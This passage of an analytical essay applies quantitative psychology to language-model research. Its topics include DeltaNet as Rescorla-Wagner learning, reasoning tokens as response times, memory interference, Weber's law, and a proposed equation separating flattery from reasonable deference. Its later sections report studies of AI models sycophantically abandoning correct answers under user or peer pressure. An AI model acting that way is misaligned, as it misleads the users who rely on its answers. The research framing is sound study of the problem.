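Looking up a query q returns qS. Like the early theories of conditioning, this rule stores whatever occurs together. Another variant, DeltaNet, subtracts what the table already returns for the key and stores only the difference:

S(new) = S + βkᵀ(v − kS)

In *Attention as Conditioning*, Qiao (2025) shows that this is the Rescorla-Wagner equation. The key stands for the cues present, the value for the outcome, and the table for the associative strengths. Then kS is the total expectation, v − kS is the prediction error, and this β replaces the product of Rescorla and Wagner's two learning rates. The proof consists of renaming the symbols. The equation describes a form of *in-context learning*, in which a model adapts to information in its prompt while its weights stay the same. It does not describe how training sets the weights.

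Because the equations are the same, Qiao could calculate how much blocking to expect. Suppose that cue A has appeared p times with the outcome and that the learning rate is α. The remaining error is (1 − α)ᵖ of what it was at the start, and everything a new cue B can gain shrinks by the same factor. The blocking index, which is the share of B's learning that A prevents, is therefore

1 − (1 − α)ᵖ

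With a rate of 0.5 and three trials, the index is 0.875. This matches the worked example for rats, in which B gained 6.25 instead of 50. Plain linear attention has no error term, so its index is exactly zero.

Qiao's simulations matched the formula to within one part in ten million, but this confirms only the algebra. The formula also assumes that the pair of cues is exactly the sum of its two parts. When Qiao used a pair that violated this assumption, the simulated index fell from 0.94 to 0.67. Soto had explained some failures to find blocking in animals in much the same way.

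Trained networks also learn how to compute their keys and values, so whether they show blocking has to be tested. Qiao trained small networks to learn associations in general, without any blocking experiments, and then tested them for blocking. Single-layer DeltaNet networks had an index of 0.084, compared with 0.002 for plain linear attention. A second test combined B with a cue for a different outcome, and gave 0.10 for DeltaNet and 0.01 to 0.04 for networks without an error term. The effect is in the predicted direction but only about a tenth as large as in the simulation. This may be partly because the first test ignores the strength of the network's response. Either way, the formula for one table does not predict the size of the effect in a whole network.

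The Rescorla-Wagner model wrongly predicts that animals won't show spontaneous recovery, but that prediction succeeds for DeltaNet. Qiao proved that a single DeltaNet table can't show spontaneous recovery as long as later keys are unrelated to the extinguished cue. Trained networks with several layers could still have shown it, and two-layer networks at first seemed to regain about 8% of the original response. But these networks also lean toward predicting the outcome after cues they have never seen, and some of the tests used prompt positions that training had not covered. Fixing both problems reduced the rise to 0.3%, and no other setting among 60 trained networks averaged more than that.

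Qiao also turned Pearce and Hall's theory into a new attention rule that learns faster about cues whose outcomes have been surprising. The rule behaved as intended in simulation, but on a task designed to favor it, the trained model barely used the new mechanism and did no better than DeltaNet (75.5% accuracy against 75.9%).

Standard attention, called *softmax attention*, has no exact counterpart among the learning models. It keeps every earlier key and value separately instead of merging them into one table. At lookup, each stored value gets a weight proportional to e^(ρ/τ), where ρ is how well its key matches the query and τ sets how selective the lookup is. The weights add up to 1. The model stores each outcome without comparing it with an expectation, so there is no prediction error and no blocking. Stored items compete only at lookup, and no classical learning rule has this kind of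 competition. For example, if food follows a cue on ten trials and fails to follow it on ten more, softmax attention averages the 20 trials and the response falls by half. In the DeltaNet simulation, trials without the outcome removed 97% of the response.

Softmax attention produces a curve like Shepard's law. As a cue becomes less similar to the original, the response falls exponentially, except where one stored item dominates. In one simulation, an exponential curve explained 99.98% of the variation, compared with 74% for a straight line. This is weak evidence of anything shared with animals, because the exponential is part of the softmax formula. The match also depends on how one measures distance. The curve is Shepard's exponential if distance is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the cosine similarity between the two keys. With the ordinary distance d between keys of length 1, it becomes a Gaussian,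 the shape that fitted Nosofsky's data, because ρ = 1 − d²/2.

### Reasoning tokens as a response time

The diffusion model is mainly a theory of response times. A language model's closest equivalent to a response time is the number of reasoning tokens it writes, since the time in seconds depends on the computer that runs it. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues reported that a reasoning model writes more tokens on problems that take people longer. For the model DeepSeek-R1, Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) gives the correlation between token counts and human response times. Among problems of the same kind, it averaged 0.57, which means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in human times. Between the averages for seven kinds of problem, the correlation was 0.97, which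 is much stronger but based on only seven points.

Three critiques followed in 2026. Vankov and colleagues changed the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote lengthy reasoning for 2 + 2. They concluded that its token counts may reflect learned wordiness rather than effort that adapts to the problem. Hu argued that the written reasoning may help a model reach its answer without faithfully recording the computation behind it. Dujmović argued by analogy that birds and cars both take longer over longer trips, but this doesn't show that they move in the same way.

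De Varda and colleagues replied that they were not claiming people and models share a procedure, but that both put more work into problems that require more, however each solves them. This seems a fair defense, but the remaining claim is modest, because almost anything that works step by step needs more steps for harder problems, as van Rooij and Baggio's adding machine does for larger numbers.

Hu and Wang found that in two GPT-OSS models, the correlation stayed at about 0.89 across tasks at all three effort settings. But this is a weak test of whether the correlation depends on effort, because the setting hardly changed how many tokens the models wrote for arithmetic. They also compared arithmetic problems that differ in a single respect, such as having three numbers to add instead of two. The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, but most of these comparisons test only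 which version takes more tokens, and any written calculation would probably be longer for the harder one. A more specific result is that having to carry a digit reliably slowed people when the problems were in numerals but not when they were in words, and the larger model's token counts had the same pattern. But a reliable effect in one format and an unreliable one in the other doesn't prove that the two effects differ.

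The match with human times also seems to depend on how a model learned to reason. Hu and Wang cite an experiment on models that learned by imitating other models' written reasoning. The imitating models had a correlation of 0.34 with human times, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

People take longer to read long questions, which could explain some of the correlation. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026), 120 people chose the better of two explanations for the events in a short story. Text length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with their response times. With length held constant, the correlations for seven reasoning models were between 0.23 and 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, had a correlation of 0.20 when the prompt told it to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of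 0.33, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. But single runs may understate the match. Averaging 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B at a higher temperature raised its correlation from 0.41 to 0.55.

The correlation does not hold for every task and model. In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more tokens for the items that took people longer, but DeepSeek-R1 did not. Token counts also don't add up the way the durations of processing stages do in Sternberg's additive factors method. If they did, adding numbers and then squaring the result would take more tokens than squaring alone. But in a study described in The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 fewer tokens for the combined task.

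### When attempts fail

The same problems can be hard for people and models, but the two differ in how long they persist. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalyzed data on visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule and applies it to a grid. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer model reasoning, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. Among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were longer.

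Wang suggests that people often give up when they stop making progress, while models keep writing. The number of changes people made to the grid partly supports this. The median was 16 changes in the fastest quarter of failed attempts, so many of these people stopped early. The median was 79 in the slowest quarter, so others worked hard and still failed. But the data don't identify the participants, and the people who persisted may have been more able or more motivated. Each model made only one attempt per puzzle, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle.

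The results were similar for intuitive judgments about causes, but less clear for problems about relations, such as working out an order from a series of comparisons. When Wang analyzed people and models separately on the relational problems, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both. In a joint analysis of the problems that both groups attempted, the models' failed attempts were longer. Each model made only five to eight errors on these problems, too few to show which result is correct.

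Slow errors alone wouldn't distinguish language models from people, because the diffusion model produces them whenever the drift rate varies from trial to trial. The diffusion model has no way to give up when no answer seems right, so it would need another process to explain the human results on these puzzles.

### Adding up letters

The diffusion model also describes how a decision maker adds up evidence, which researchers can test directly. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. In a typical trial there were 40 letters, 22 of one kind and 18 of the other. Every letter should count equally, whatever its position. To find out how much each one did count, Xue and colleagues fitted

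y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here y is how strongly the model's final answer favored the first target, and each x is +1 for the first target, −1 for the second and 0 for any other letter. Each weight w measures how much the letter at that position influenced the answer.

When the models answered directly, the last few letters had by far the most weight and those in the middle had little. On average they did about as well as guessing. When the models reasoned first, they did better and the weights became nearly equal, as they would be if the models had added up all the evidence.

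Unlike the diffusion model's decision times, the number of reasoning tokens grew mainly with the number of letters and much less with how close the two counts were, because the models went back and recounted the letters. A person counting a written list would probably do the same. Telling the models whether they had been right didn't improve their direct answers. Over ten games in one conversation, those answers got worse and relied even more on the latest letters, while the models became more confident.

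Token counts would also become less useful if models solved more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, because a low count would no longer show that a problem was easy. High counts can also be misleading. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of open models in which 30% to 60% of reasoning steps had little influence on answers to math questions. The diffusion model separates non-decision time from decision time, but the correlations between tokens and seconds are not corrected in this way.

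### Old and new information in memory

Psychologists distinguish *proactive interference*, in which old information makes new information harder to remember, from *retroactive interference*, in which new information makes old information harder to remember. Wang and Sun (2025) tested proactive interference in language models in *Unable to Forget*. They gave the models a long list that repeatedly updated the values of up to 46 categories. The entry for "tools" might be a plunger, then a ruler, then a hammer, with updates to other categories in between. At the end, the models had to give the latest value for each category.

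As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

accuracy ≈ a − b ln(n)

Each doubling of n, the number of values, therefore lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. The formula can hold only over a middle range, because accuracy can't go above 100% or below zero. Accuracy generally fell more slowly in larger models. It also fell when Wang and Sun kept the length of the list constant, so longer prompts were not the only cause. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the same category, and telling the models to ignore old values made little difference. But earlier research had found that in people, adding more old information does little further harm after a certain point.

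The shape of the curve depended on the order of the updates. When they came in strict sequence rather than random order, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to some number of updates and then suddenly dropped to nearly zero. The logarithmic curve therefore describes one kind of list and can't be a general law of how these models forget.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) compared both kinds of interference in 39 models. Every model saw the same kind of list and had to give either the first or the latest value for each of 46 categories. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both questions. Accuracy for first values was 96% with 50 values per category, then fell to 73% with 100, 46% with 200 and 25% with 300. Accuracy for latest values was 3% with 300 values per category.

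In experiments where people learn pairs of words, new pairs usually disrupt old ones more than old pairs disrupt new ones. All 39 models showed the reverse, but the size of the difference varied widely. On a score that combines all the list lengths and has a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 got 186 for first values and 22 for latest values, while Claude Opus 4.5 got 178 and 170.

Chattaraj and Raj conclude that the two kinds of interference involve different mechanisms. Parameter count explained 49% of the variation in models' scores for first values but only 6% for latest values, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.21. When models got the first value wrong, they most often gave no value at all, whereas when they got the latest value wrong, they most often gave an earlier one from the same category. But the correlation is uncertain, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.49,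 and Wang and Sun had found that parameter count explained 26% of the variation for latest values.

The comparison with people is also indirect, because Chattaraj and Raj took the human pattern from earlier experiments. They note that people too can show more proactive interference after extensive earlier learning, and a list with 299 old values for every new one is an extreme case of such learning. One of the two questions may also be easier to answer than the other. The design seems to put all 46 first values at the start of the list, while the latest values are scattered among the final updates. If those updates are in random order, the latest value for a category is on average about 46 entries from the end, and the one furthest back is about 200 from the end. This difference in position could account for some of the reversal.

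Qiao's equations allow a more exact prediction for some models. If a DeltaNet table receives ten different values for the same key at a learning rate of 0.5, the latest value has a weight of 0.5 and the first only about 0.001, so new information should disrupt old information, as it usually does in people. Plain linear attention gives all ten values equal weight. So does softmax attention if the keys are identical, so a softmax model needs information about position to find the latest value. These predictions apply to a single attention component, and a trained model with many layers may behave differently.

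Qiao also derived how much a linear attention table can hold. If each key consists of d numbers and the table stores n random pairs, the average squared error in a recalled value is

(n − 1) / d

relative to the size of the value. With d = 100, storing 26 pairs produces an error of 25%. A table that has to reproduce values accurately can therefore hold a number of pairs roughly proportional to d. If the model only has to pick the right value from a known set, capacity grows almost with d². In simulations the exponents were 1.22 and 1.89, reasonably close to the predicted 1 and 2. As with Miller's seven items and Cowan's four, the capacity depends partly on the standard of accuracy.

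### Weber's law inside and outside the model

Research on magnitude separates a model's internal activations from its behavior more clearly. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli gave models sentences containing numbers from 1 to 1,000, durations from a second to a year, and distances from a meter to 1,000 kilometers. He then measured how far apart the model's activations were for every pair of magnitudes. If the spacing is logarithmic, 10 and 100 should be as far apart as 100 and 1,000. If it is linear, the second pair should be ten times as far apart as the first.

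Logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing in all 96 cases Cacioli tested, which covered two models (Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B), three kinds of magnitude and 16 layers per model. In Llama's best layers, logarithmic spacing explained 83% to 88% of the variation for numbers, compared with 14% to 32% for linear spacing. This fits the idea that a logarithmic code suits magnitudes that are mostly small. In a sample of web text containing six million whole numbers, the frequency of a number n was proportional to about 1/n^0.77. The evidence is only correlational, because Cacioli did not train models on text with a different distribution of magnitudes.

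The models' answers followed Weber's law much less consistently. In the main test of behavior, the models had to choose the larger of two quantities written in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger quantity was 5% greater to 89% when it was three times the smaller one. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range for numbers, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's answers depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio. It scored 50% when comparing ordinary numerals, because it favored one answer position. A third model, Qwen-2.5-7B, behaved more like Llama.

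For durations and distances, both main models did no better than chance, although their internal spacing was just as logarithmic as for numbers. The models may be unable to use this information, or they may have failed to convert units, because the questions mixed units such as a year and 200 days. Cacioli had planned a single-unit version in case this happened but did not run it.

Even without that problem, logarithmic spacing would not guarantee Weber's law. In Zhou and colleagues' model, a logarithmic average produces the law only if the noise is constant, and the noise can't be measured from the distances between average activations. The spacing also doesn't show whether the language model uses those activations to compare numbers.

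Cacioli tested this by shifting Llama's activations along the direction that represents magnitude. In an early layer, where the logarithmic spacing was weaker, the shift changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as a shift in a random direction. In the later layer where the spacing was clearest, the shift had barely more effect than a random one, though that layer might still use magnitude in a way that a shift along one direction can't detect. The Llama base model, which had no instruction tuning, had equally clear logarithmic spacing for numbers but scored 50% on the comparisons because it couldn't follow the instructions.

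## Which features of the successful areas language model research can copy

Researchers who study language models already borrow a good deal from psychology. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Incomplete Bridge*, found 3,962 papers about language models at leading AI venues between 2023 and 2025, and about a quarter of them cited psychology. They warn that this borrowing can be superficial and can rely too much on a few famous theories. Copying the working methods of the five successful areas is a different idea, and the argument for it has three premises:

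1. Certain features of those areas helped to produce cumulative theory.
2. Research on language models can have the same features.
3. The features would work for the behaviors people care about in language models, such as refusing requests, flattering users and keeping a stable character.

The history of psychology gives the first premise only moderate support. The features probably help, but they don't guarantee success. The five areas were chosen because they succeeded, and Hull's theory of learning collapsed despite its equations and well-controlled experiments. The best evidence comes from cases where a feature produced a specific result. The shared prediction error led researchers to overexpectation, and ROC curves showed that belief bias researchers had used a bad measure for three decades.

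### Graded manipulations and whole curves

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with people or tell them what they want to hear. A simple test measures a single difference, between the model's answers with and without a user's opinion in the prompt. A psychophysicist would instead increase the pressure to agree in steps and plot the model's answers as a curve. This is easier with a language model than with a person, because the experimenter can change one number in the prompt, keep every other word, and start again from the same state.

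*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) did something like this with 23 open models. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after reading that other models disagreed. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, one wrong peer reversed 11.2% of the correct answers and four unanimous ones reversed 22.8%. On SimpleQA, where models must recall a fact without answer options, the figures were 42.5% and 71.0%. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) varied the share of peers who disagreed and found S-shaped curves like psychometric functions. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini changed even when a minority did.

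Finding a scale for pressure is harder. Hussain and Nielbo found that unanimous peers reversed fewer MMLU answers when they claimed to be certain (18.6%) than when they simply stated the answer, although one would expect confidence to make them more persuasive. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models conformed to a norm 80% to 88% of the time, with no steady rise from a casual remark to an executive order. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that an appeal to authority worked better than an appeal to social consensus in a single message, but worse when the pressure continued over several messages. If an experimenter labels three prompts "weak", "medium" and "strong", the labels may therefore reflect only the experimenter's intuitions about how much pressure each prompt applies. Countable quantities, such as the number of peers, are safer.

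Steering is another graded manipulation. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models toward roles such as critic and plotted sycophancy against steering strength. In Gemma, the effect stood out from that of random directions at a strength of 1,000. In Qwen, some kinds of steering already degraded the output at 500. Steering strengths therefore can't be compared directly across models, and strong enough steering can change much more than sycophancy.

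### Parameters that move one at a time

Hussain and Nielbo's experiment also shows what selective influence could add. They measured how often a model kept a correct answer when its peers were wrong, and how often it accepted a correct answer after getting the question wrong alone. Accepting good advice is like a hit in signal detection theory, and accepting bad advice is like a false alarm.

Hussain and Nielbo tested five instructions meant to reduce conformity, all of which required an immediate answer. Every instruction that significantly helped models resist wrong peers also made them reject more correct ones. The best of the published methods preserved 7.9 percentage points of correct answers on MMLU but lost 15.3 points of useful corrections. Hussain and Nielbo wrote one of the five instructions to avoid this trade-off, but it did no better. The rates of resisting wrong peers and rejecting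 correct ones had a nearly linear relationship, with R² between 0.80 and 0.90 on three tests.

In signal detection terms, the instructions seem to have shifted the criterion without changing sensitivity, much as system prompts do for refusals. Asking models to reason first, by contrast, must have raised sensitivity, because on MMLU it improved both resistance to wrong peers (by 7.2 points) and acceptance of correct ones (by 9.6). In a study with only wrong peers, both the criterion shift and the rise in sensitivity would have looked like improvements.

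This interpretation is limited for two reasons. The line has only six points, too few to distinguish a straight line from a slightly curved ROC. The hits and false alarms also come from different questions, because a model can accept a correction only on a question it got wrong. Models probably have less knowledge relevant to those questions, and may accept any advice more often when they are uncertain, without evaluating it.

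Testing selective influence is easier with language models because the same model can be used in every condition without fatigue or memory of the others. But an instruction in words can change many things at once, as it does with people. A model may not even have a single sycophantic tendency for an instruction to change. According to *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), flattery from the user and group agreement both make a model more sycophantic, but they act mainly through different directions in its internal activations.

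### Many trials, but of what?

Smith and Little's small-N designs need hundreds of trials from each participant, and a language model can supply millions. However, repeating a prompt at a temperature of zero produces the same answer. At higher temperatures, repetition gives a very precise estimate of how the model responds to one wording, but that wording may not be typical.

Extra answers to one wording can't remove that error, just as extra trials barely improve an average over four people. Suppose the spread between wordings is 10 percentage points and the spread between answers to the same wording is 50. An experimenter who collects 1,000 answers to one wording will have an error of about 10 points. Dividing the 1,000 answers evenly among 25 wordings cuts the error to about 2.5 points.

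Researchers can also measure sensitivity to wording separately. *SyPS* (2026) scores it as the share of wording pairs for which a model's behavior differs. A model that is sycophantic under two of four wordings differs on four of the six pairs and scores 0.67. A model that is sycophantic under all four wordings scores zero, so a low score shows that a model is consistent, not that it is honest.

It is less clear what counts as an individual. The same weights can behave differently under another system prompt, and companies replace their models quickly. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 in May 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Open models are better long-term subjects because anyone can keep a copy. Estimates for an old model stay useful if its successors follow the same curve with different parameters, but researchers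 have to check this for each new model.

The models Hussain and Nielbo tested differed fairly consistently in conformity within one format. Their conformity rankings on two multiple-choice tests were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but the correlations with SimpleQA were only 0.74 and 0.65. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat was the least conformist model on both multiple-choice tests but still gave up 63% of its correct answers on SimpleQA.

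The training data of language models also probably includes descriptions of the classic experiments. In a copy of Solomon Asch's study, in which people agreed with a group that was plainly wrong, a model might reproduce the textbook result from its training data. Psychologists have the same problem on a smaller scale. In the ego depletion study, for example, 42 people already knew that the puzzles were unsolvable. New cover stories and invented materials help, as does testing exact curves, since textbooks usually report only that people conformed.

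### A shared list and stated limits

Working memory researchers agreed on a list of findings that every theory should explain, and a similar list for sycophancy could start with Hussain and Nielbo's results. Conformity grew with the number of wrong peers and fell when one peer gave the correct answer. More accurate models conformed less (r = −0.64 on MMLU), but model size was almost uncorrelated with conformity (r = 0.01). Models also conformed less on subjects where they were more accurate (r = −0.92 across the 57 subjects in MMLU). A theory would also have to explain why conformity depends on the number of peers but seems not to depend on the authority behind a norm.

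Researchers could easily retest the findings on such a list with every new model, which nobody can do with people. The list would also discourage them from inventing a new name for each result. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models*, cite an analysis of a psychological test database that found more than 38,000 distinct constructs. The main risk is that developers will train their models on the published tests, so the list should describe findings in general terms and each laboratory should write its own questions.

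A theory also needs stated limits. Reasoning improved both of Hussain and Nielbo's rates on MMLU, but on SimpleQA and a test of hard science questions it improved one rate and worsened the other. They suggest that reasoning helps when a model can reliably work out the answer. That limit is more useful than saying the result holds "on MMLU", because it predicts what should happen on tests nobody has tried. Such limits are harder to set for language models than for gray patches, because people use the models for almost everything.

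### Turning "models flatter users" into an experiment

The claim that language models flatter users describes an effect. To build a formal model of that effect, a researcher first has to separate flattery from reasonable deference, such as when an assistant changes its answer because the user is usually right.

Guo and colleagues took a step in this direction by asking six open models each question 100 times, and GPT-5.4 50 times, to see how much the answers varied. A user then suggested a new, wrong option. On average, models switched on 10% to 29% of the questions they had always answered the same way, depending on the subject, and on 30% to 40% of the others. Guo and colleagues call the first kind of switching "pure sycophancy". That name may be too strong, because a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times, and switching became more common when the user seemed to be an expert.

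The following hypothetical experiment measures deference separately. Each question has two possible answers, and the user favors one of them. In a conversation without the user's opinion, the experimenter measures x, the log odds that the assistant picks the answer the user will favor. The user then states her opinion, and the prompt varies two numbers. One is r, the share of similar questions she has answered correctly in the past, which is evidence about who is right. The other is n, the number of colleagues she has already told, which is nearly irrelevant to the truth but makes a correction more embarrassing. A simple model of the log odds L that the assistant agrees with her is

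L = kx + w ln[r / (1 − r)] + fn

Here k is the weight the assistant gives its own evidence, w is the weight it gives the user's record, and f is its flattery per colleague. If its log odds reflect how confident it should be, and its mistakes are independent of the user's, the ideal values are k = 1, w = 1 and f = 0.

Suppose that x is −2, so the assistant alone would pick the user's answer 12% of the time, and that k is 1 and f is 0.5. A user's record of 50% adds nothing to L. If she has told four colleagues, L rises to 0 and the assistant agrees with her half the time.

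Each parameter has its own test of selective influence. A harder question should change only x. An instruction to be candid should lower f but leave k and w unchanged. If it also lowers w, the assistant has become more stubborn as well as more honest, which is the trade-off that Hussain and Nielbo found.

The experimenter can estimate k and f from trials with a 50% record, and w from trials in which the user has told nobody. The equation then predicts every other combination without fitting any more parameters. If w is 1, x is −2, the record is 80% and the user has told two colleagues, then L is −2 + 1.39 + 1 = 0.39, and the assistant should agree about 60% of the time. An observed rate of 30% or 90% would count against the equation.

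A rival model could explain some of the same data. In this model, the assistant sometimes gives in completely, whatever its own evidence, and otherwise answers as it would have alone. If it gives in 43% of the time, this model also predicts 50% agreement in the example with four colleagues. The table compares the two models on other questions, still with a 50% record and four colleagues.

| x | Picks the user's answer when alone | Agrees, if flattery adds to the log odds | Agrees, if it sometimes gives in completely |
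|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.2% | 2% | 43% |
| −4 | 2% | 12% | 44% |
| −2 | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 72% |

The two models' predictions differ most on questions where the assistant is confident, so the experiment needs many of those. Guo and colleagues' data contain hints of both patterns. On economics questions, the fitted switching rate for Llama 3.3 70B rose from about 10% when its answers never varied to nearly 100% when they varied most, as it would if pressure added to the log odds. But Qwen 2.5 32B switched on 49% of the medical diagnosis questions it had answered identically 100 times, which looks more like giving in. Repeated sampling can't settle the question, because 100 identical answers are about equally likely whether x is −7 or −15. Researchers can solve this problem by reading the probabilities of an open model's answers directly.

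The equation could fail in other ways. Telling eight colleagues might have no more effect than telling one, just as the source of a norm made little difference in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*. Or the value of f estimated from trivia questions might not predict how often the assistant praises a bad chess move. Before collecting data, the experimenter should also check that the analysis recovers known values from simulated answers. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) did a similar check by applying its sycophancy measures to made-up responses that were perfectly resistant, completely sycophantic or randomly shuffled.

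### An equation that excludes nothing

Surprisal theory shows why it matters that x and n are measured independently of the assistant's agreement. The theory holds that words are harder to process when they are less predictable:

difficulty = −a ln q + b

Here q is the probability a language model gives the word in its context, a is a positive constant, and b is a baseline that can depend on the context. Psycholinguists often estimate difficulty from reading times.

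Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, proves that under mild conditions, for any pattern of difficulty, some language model fits it. Suppose that three words could come next and that their difficulties are 1, 2 and 3. A language model could give them probabilities proportional to e^(−1), e^(−2) and e^(−3), or about 67%, 24% and 9%. Their surprisals, −ln q, would then be 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41. Each is 0.59 less than the word's difficulty, and the constant b makes up the difference. If the first word had been the hardest, another language model would have fitted just as well.

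The theory becomes testable once something other than reading times determines which language model to use. Cotterell argues that for two decades researchers implicitly assumed that the right model was the one closest to the text people write. In that case, better language models should predict reading times better. But in 2023 Oh and Schuler found that predictions improve with model size only up to a point and then get worse. Cotterell concludes that researchers need a different constraint on the choice of model, such as the limits of human memory. He compares this to "survival of the fittest", which is an empty phrase unless biologists work out fitness from an animal's body and environment rather than from how many offspring it leaves.

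This resembles Jones and Dzhafarov's argument that the diffusion model can fit anything if its drift rates may follow any distribution. As with the diffusion model, the language models used in practice are less flexible than the proof allows, though researchers should not rely on this. Cotterell mentions an experiment in which language models trained on reading times still failed to reproduce a known difference between two kinds of relative clause.

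A good fit also doesn't show how a model reached its predictions. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared two small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. The models' final word probabilities correlated at 0.92, but the probabilities developed gradually from layer to layer in Pythia and changed sharply at the end in GPT-2.

Research on flattery could easily become circular in the same way. If "pressure" means whatever makes an assistant give in, then the claim that assistants give in more under greater pressure can't be wrong.

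### Prediction without a theory

Centaur has the opposite problem: it makes precise predictions that could fail but does little to explain them. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialized psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. The typical probability it gave to people's actual choices was about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialized models.

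It also did well on tasks outside its training data. After training on a task about spaceships, it predicted people's choices in a version about magic carpets. In another task, it predicted choices among three options after seeing only a two-option version.

Critics say Centaur isn't a theory of the mind, and by Meehl's standards they seem right. It predicts quantities and transfers to new tasks, but none of its billions of parameters stands for something like caution or a learning rate, so if it fails, researchers can't trace the failure to a particular assumption. Wulff, who helped build Centaur, and Mata also warn that successful prediction doesn't necessarily bring understanding.

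Centaur can still be useful for building theories. If a similar network predicted an assistant's agreement much better than the flattery equation did, researchers would know the equation was missing something. They could then look for the questions where the two predictions differed most. The network alone wouldn't show whether to change f, w or the form of the equation.

### From refusals to stable character

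The five areas mostly studied quick, repeatable responses, and language model refusals are similar. Researchers can score the response to each request, and they can vary how dangerous the request is separately from the instructions the model is given. Flattery is harder to study, because the experiment has to distinguish it from reasonable deference.

Character is the hardest case because it means behaving consistently across many kinds of situation. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. If training against flattery generalizes as poorly, it could lower f on trivia questions but leave it unchanged when users ask for comments on their poems.

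The narrowness depends partly on the training. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that some training methods work far outside the situations they cover. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's principles improved Claude's behavior on tests that were very different from this material. Training on examples of good behavior was often not enough, and teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others worked better.

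Shepard's law suggests describing generalization with a curve instead of calling it "narrow" or "broad". Researchers could train a model to be candid in one context and measure how quickly the change fades as the test contexts become less similar. A better training method would produce a flatter curve. Researchers would need to measure similarity without using the training results; otherwise the curve, like unconstrained surprisal theory, could fit any result. Nobody knows whether a single measure of similarity would work for character.

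A theory could also describe how training produces a trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training setups. Training is a promising subject for cumulative theory because researchers can repeat it with one thing changed, which they can't do with a person's upbringing.

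### Does the field need this?

One objection is that research on language models is already cumulative, at least for grammar. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* gives an example. In 2018, researchers trained networks to turn statements into questions. For "the boy who is smiling can dance", the correct rule moves "can" to the front because it belongs to the main clause. But the networks learned a rule based on word order, which could move "is". In 2025, other researchers used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the correct kind of rule.

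In this case, later work traced a failure to a specific choice, which is one of the tests of cumulative theory. But grammar research had a large advantage because linguists had already described in detail which sentences are possible and why. Futrell and Mahowald, who wrote the reply, say that their own work on language models would have been impossible without linguistics. The example is good evidence that studies of language models can build on one another when a precise theory guides them, but research on flattery has no comparable theory to borrow.

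Researchers seem unlikely to understand the mechanisms inside language models well enough to do without theories of behavior any time soon. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its aim of fully understanding these mechanisms, toward work that could help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Even an exact equation for one component may not predict what a whole model does, as the weak blocking in trained DeltaNet networks showed.

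In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that methods for finding something like beliefs or intentions inside a model are too fragile to use alone, and that researchers should combine them with severe tests of behavior in many contexts. Suppose researchers running the flattery experiment find an internal direction that makes an assistant agree less. They can't call it a "flattery direction" until behavioral tests show whether it lowers f or merely makes the assistant ignore good advice.

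Behavioral tests also have limits, which may be getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its text reveals less about how it reached an answer. Internal measurements could help show whether two assistants with the same f give in for the same reason.
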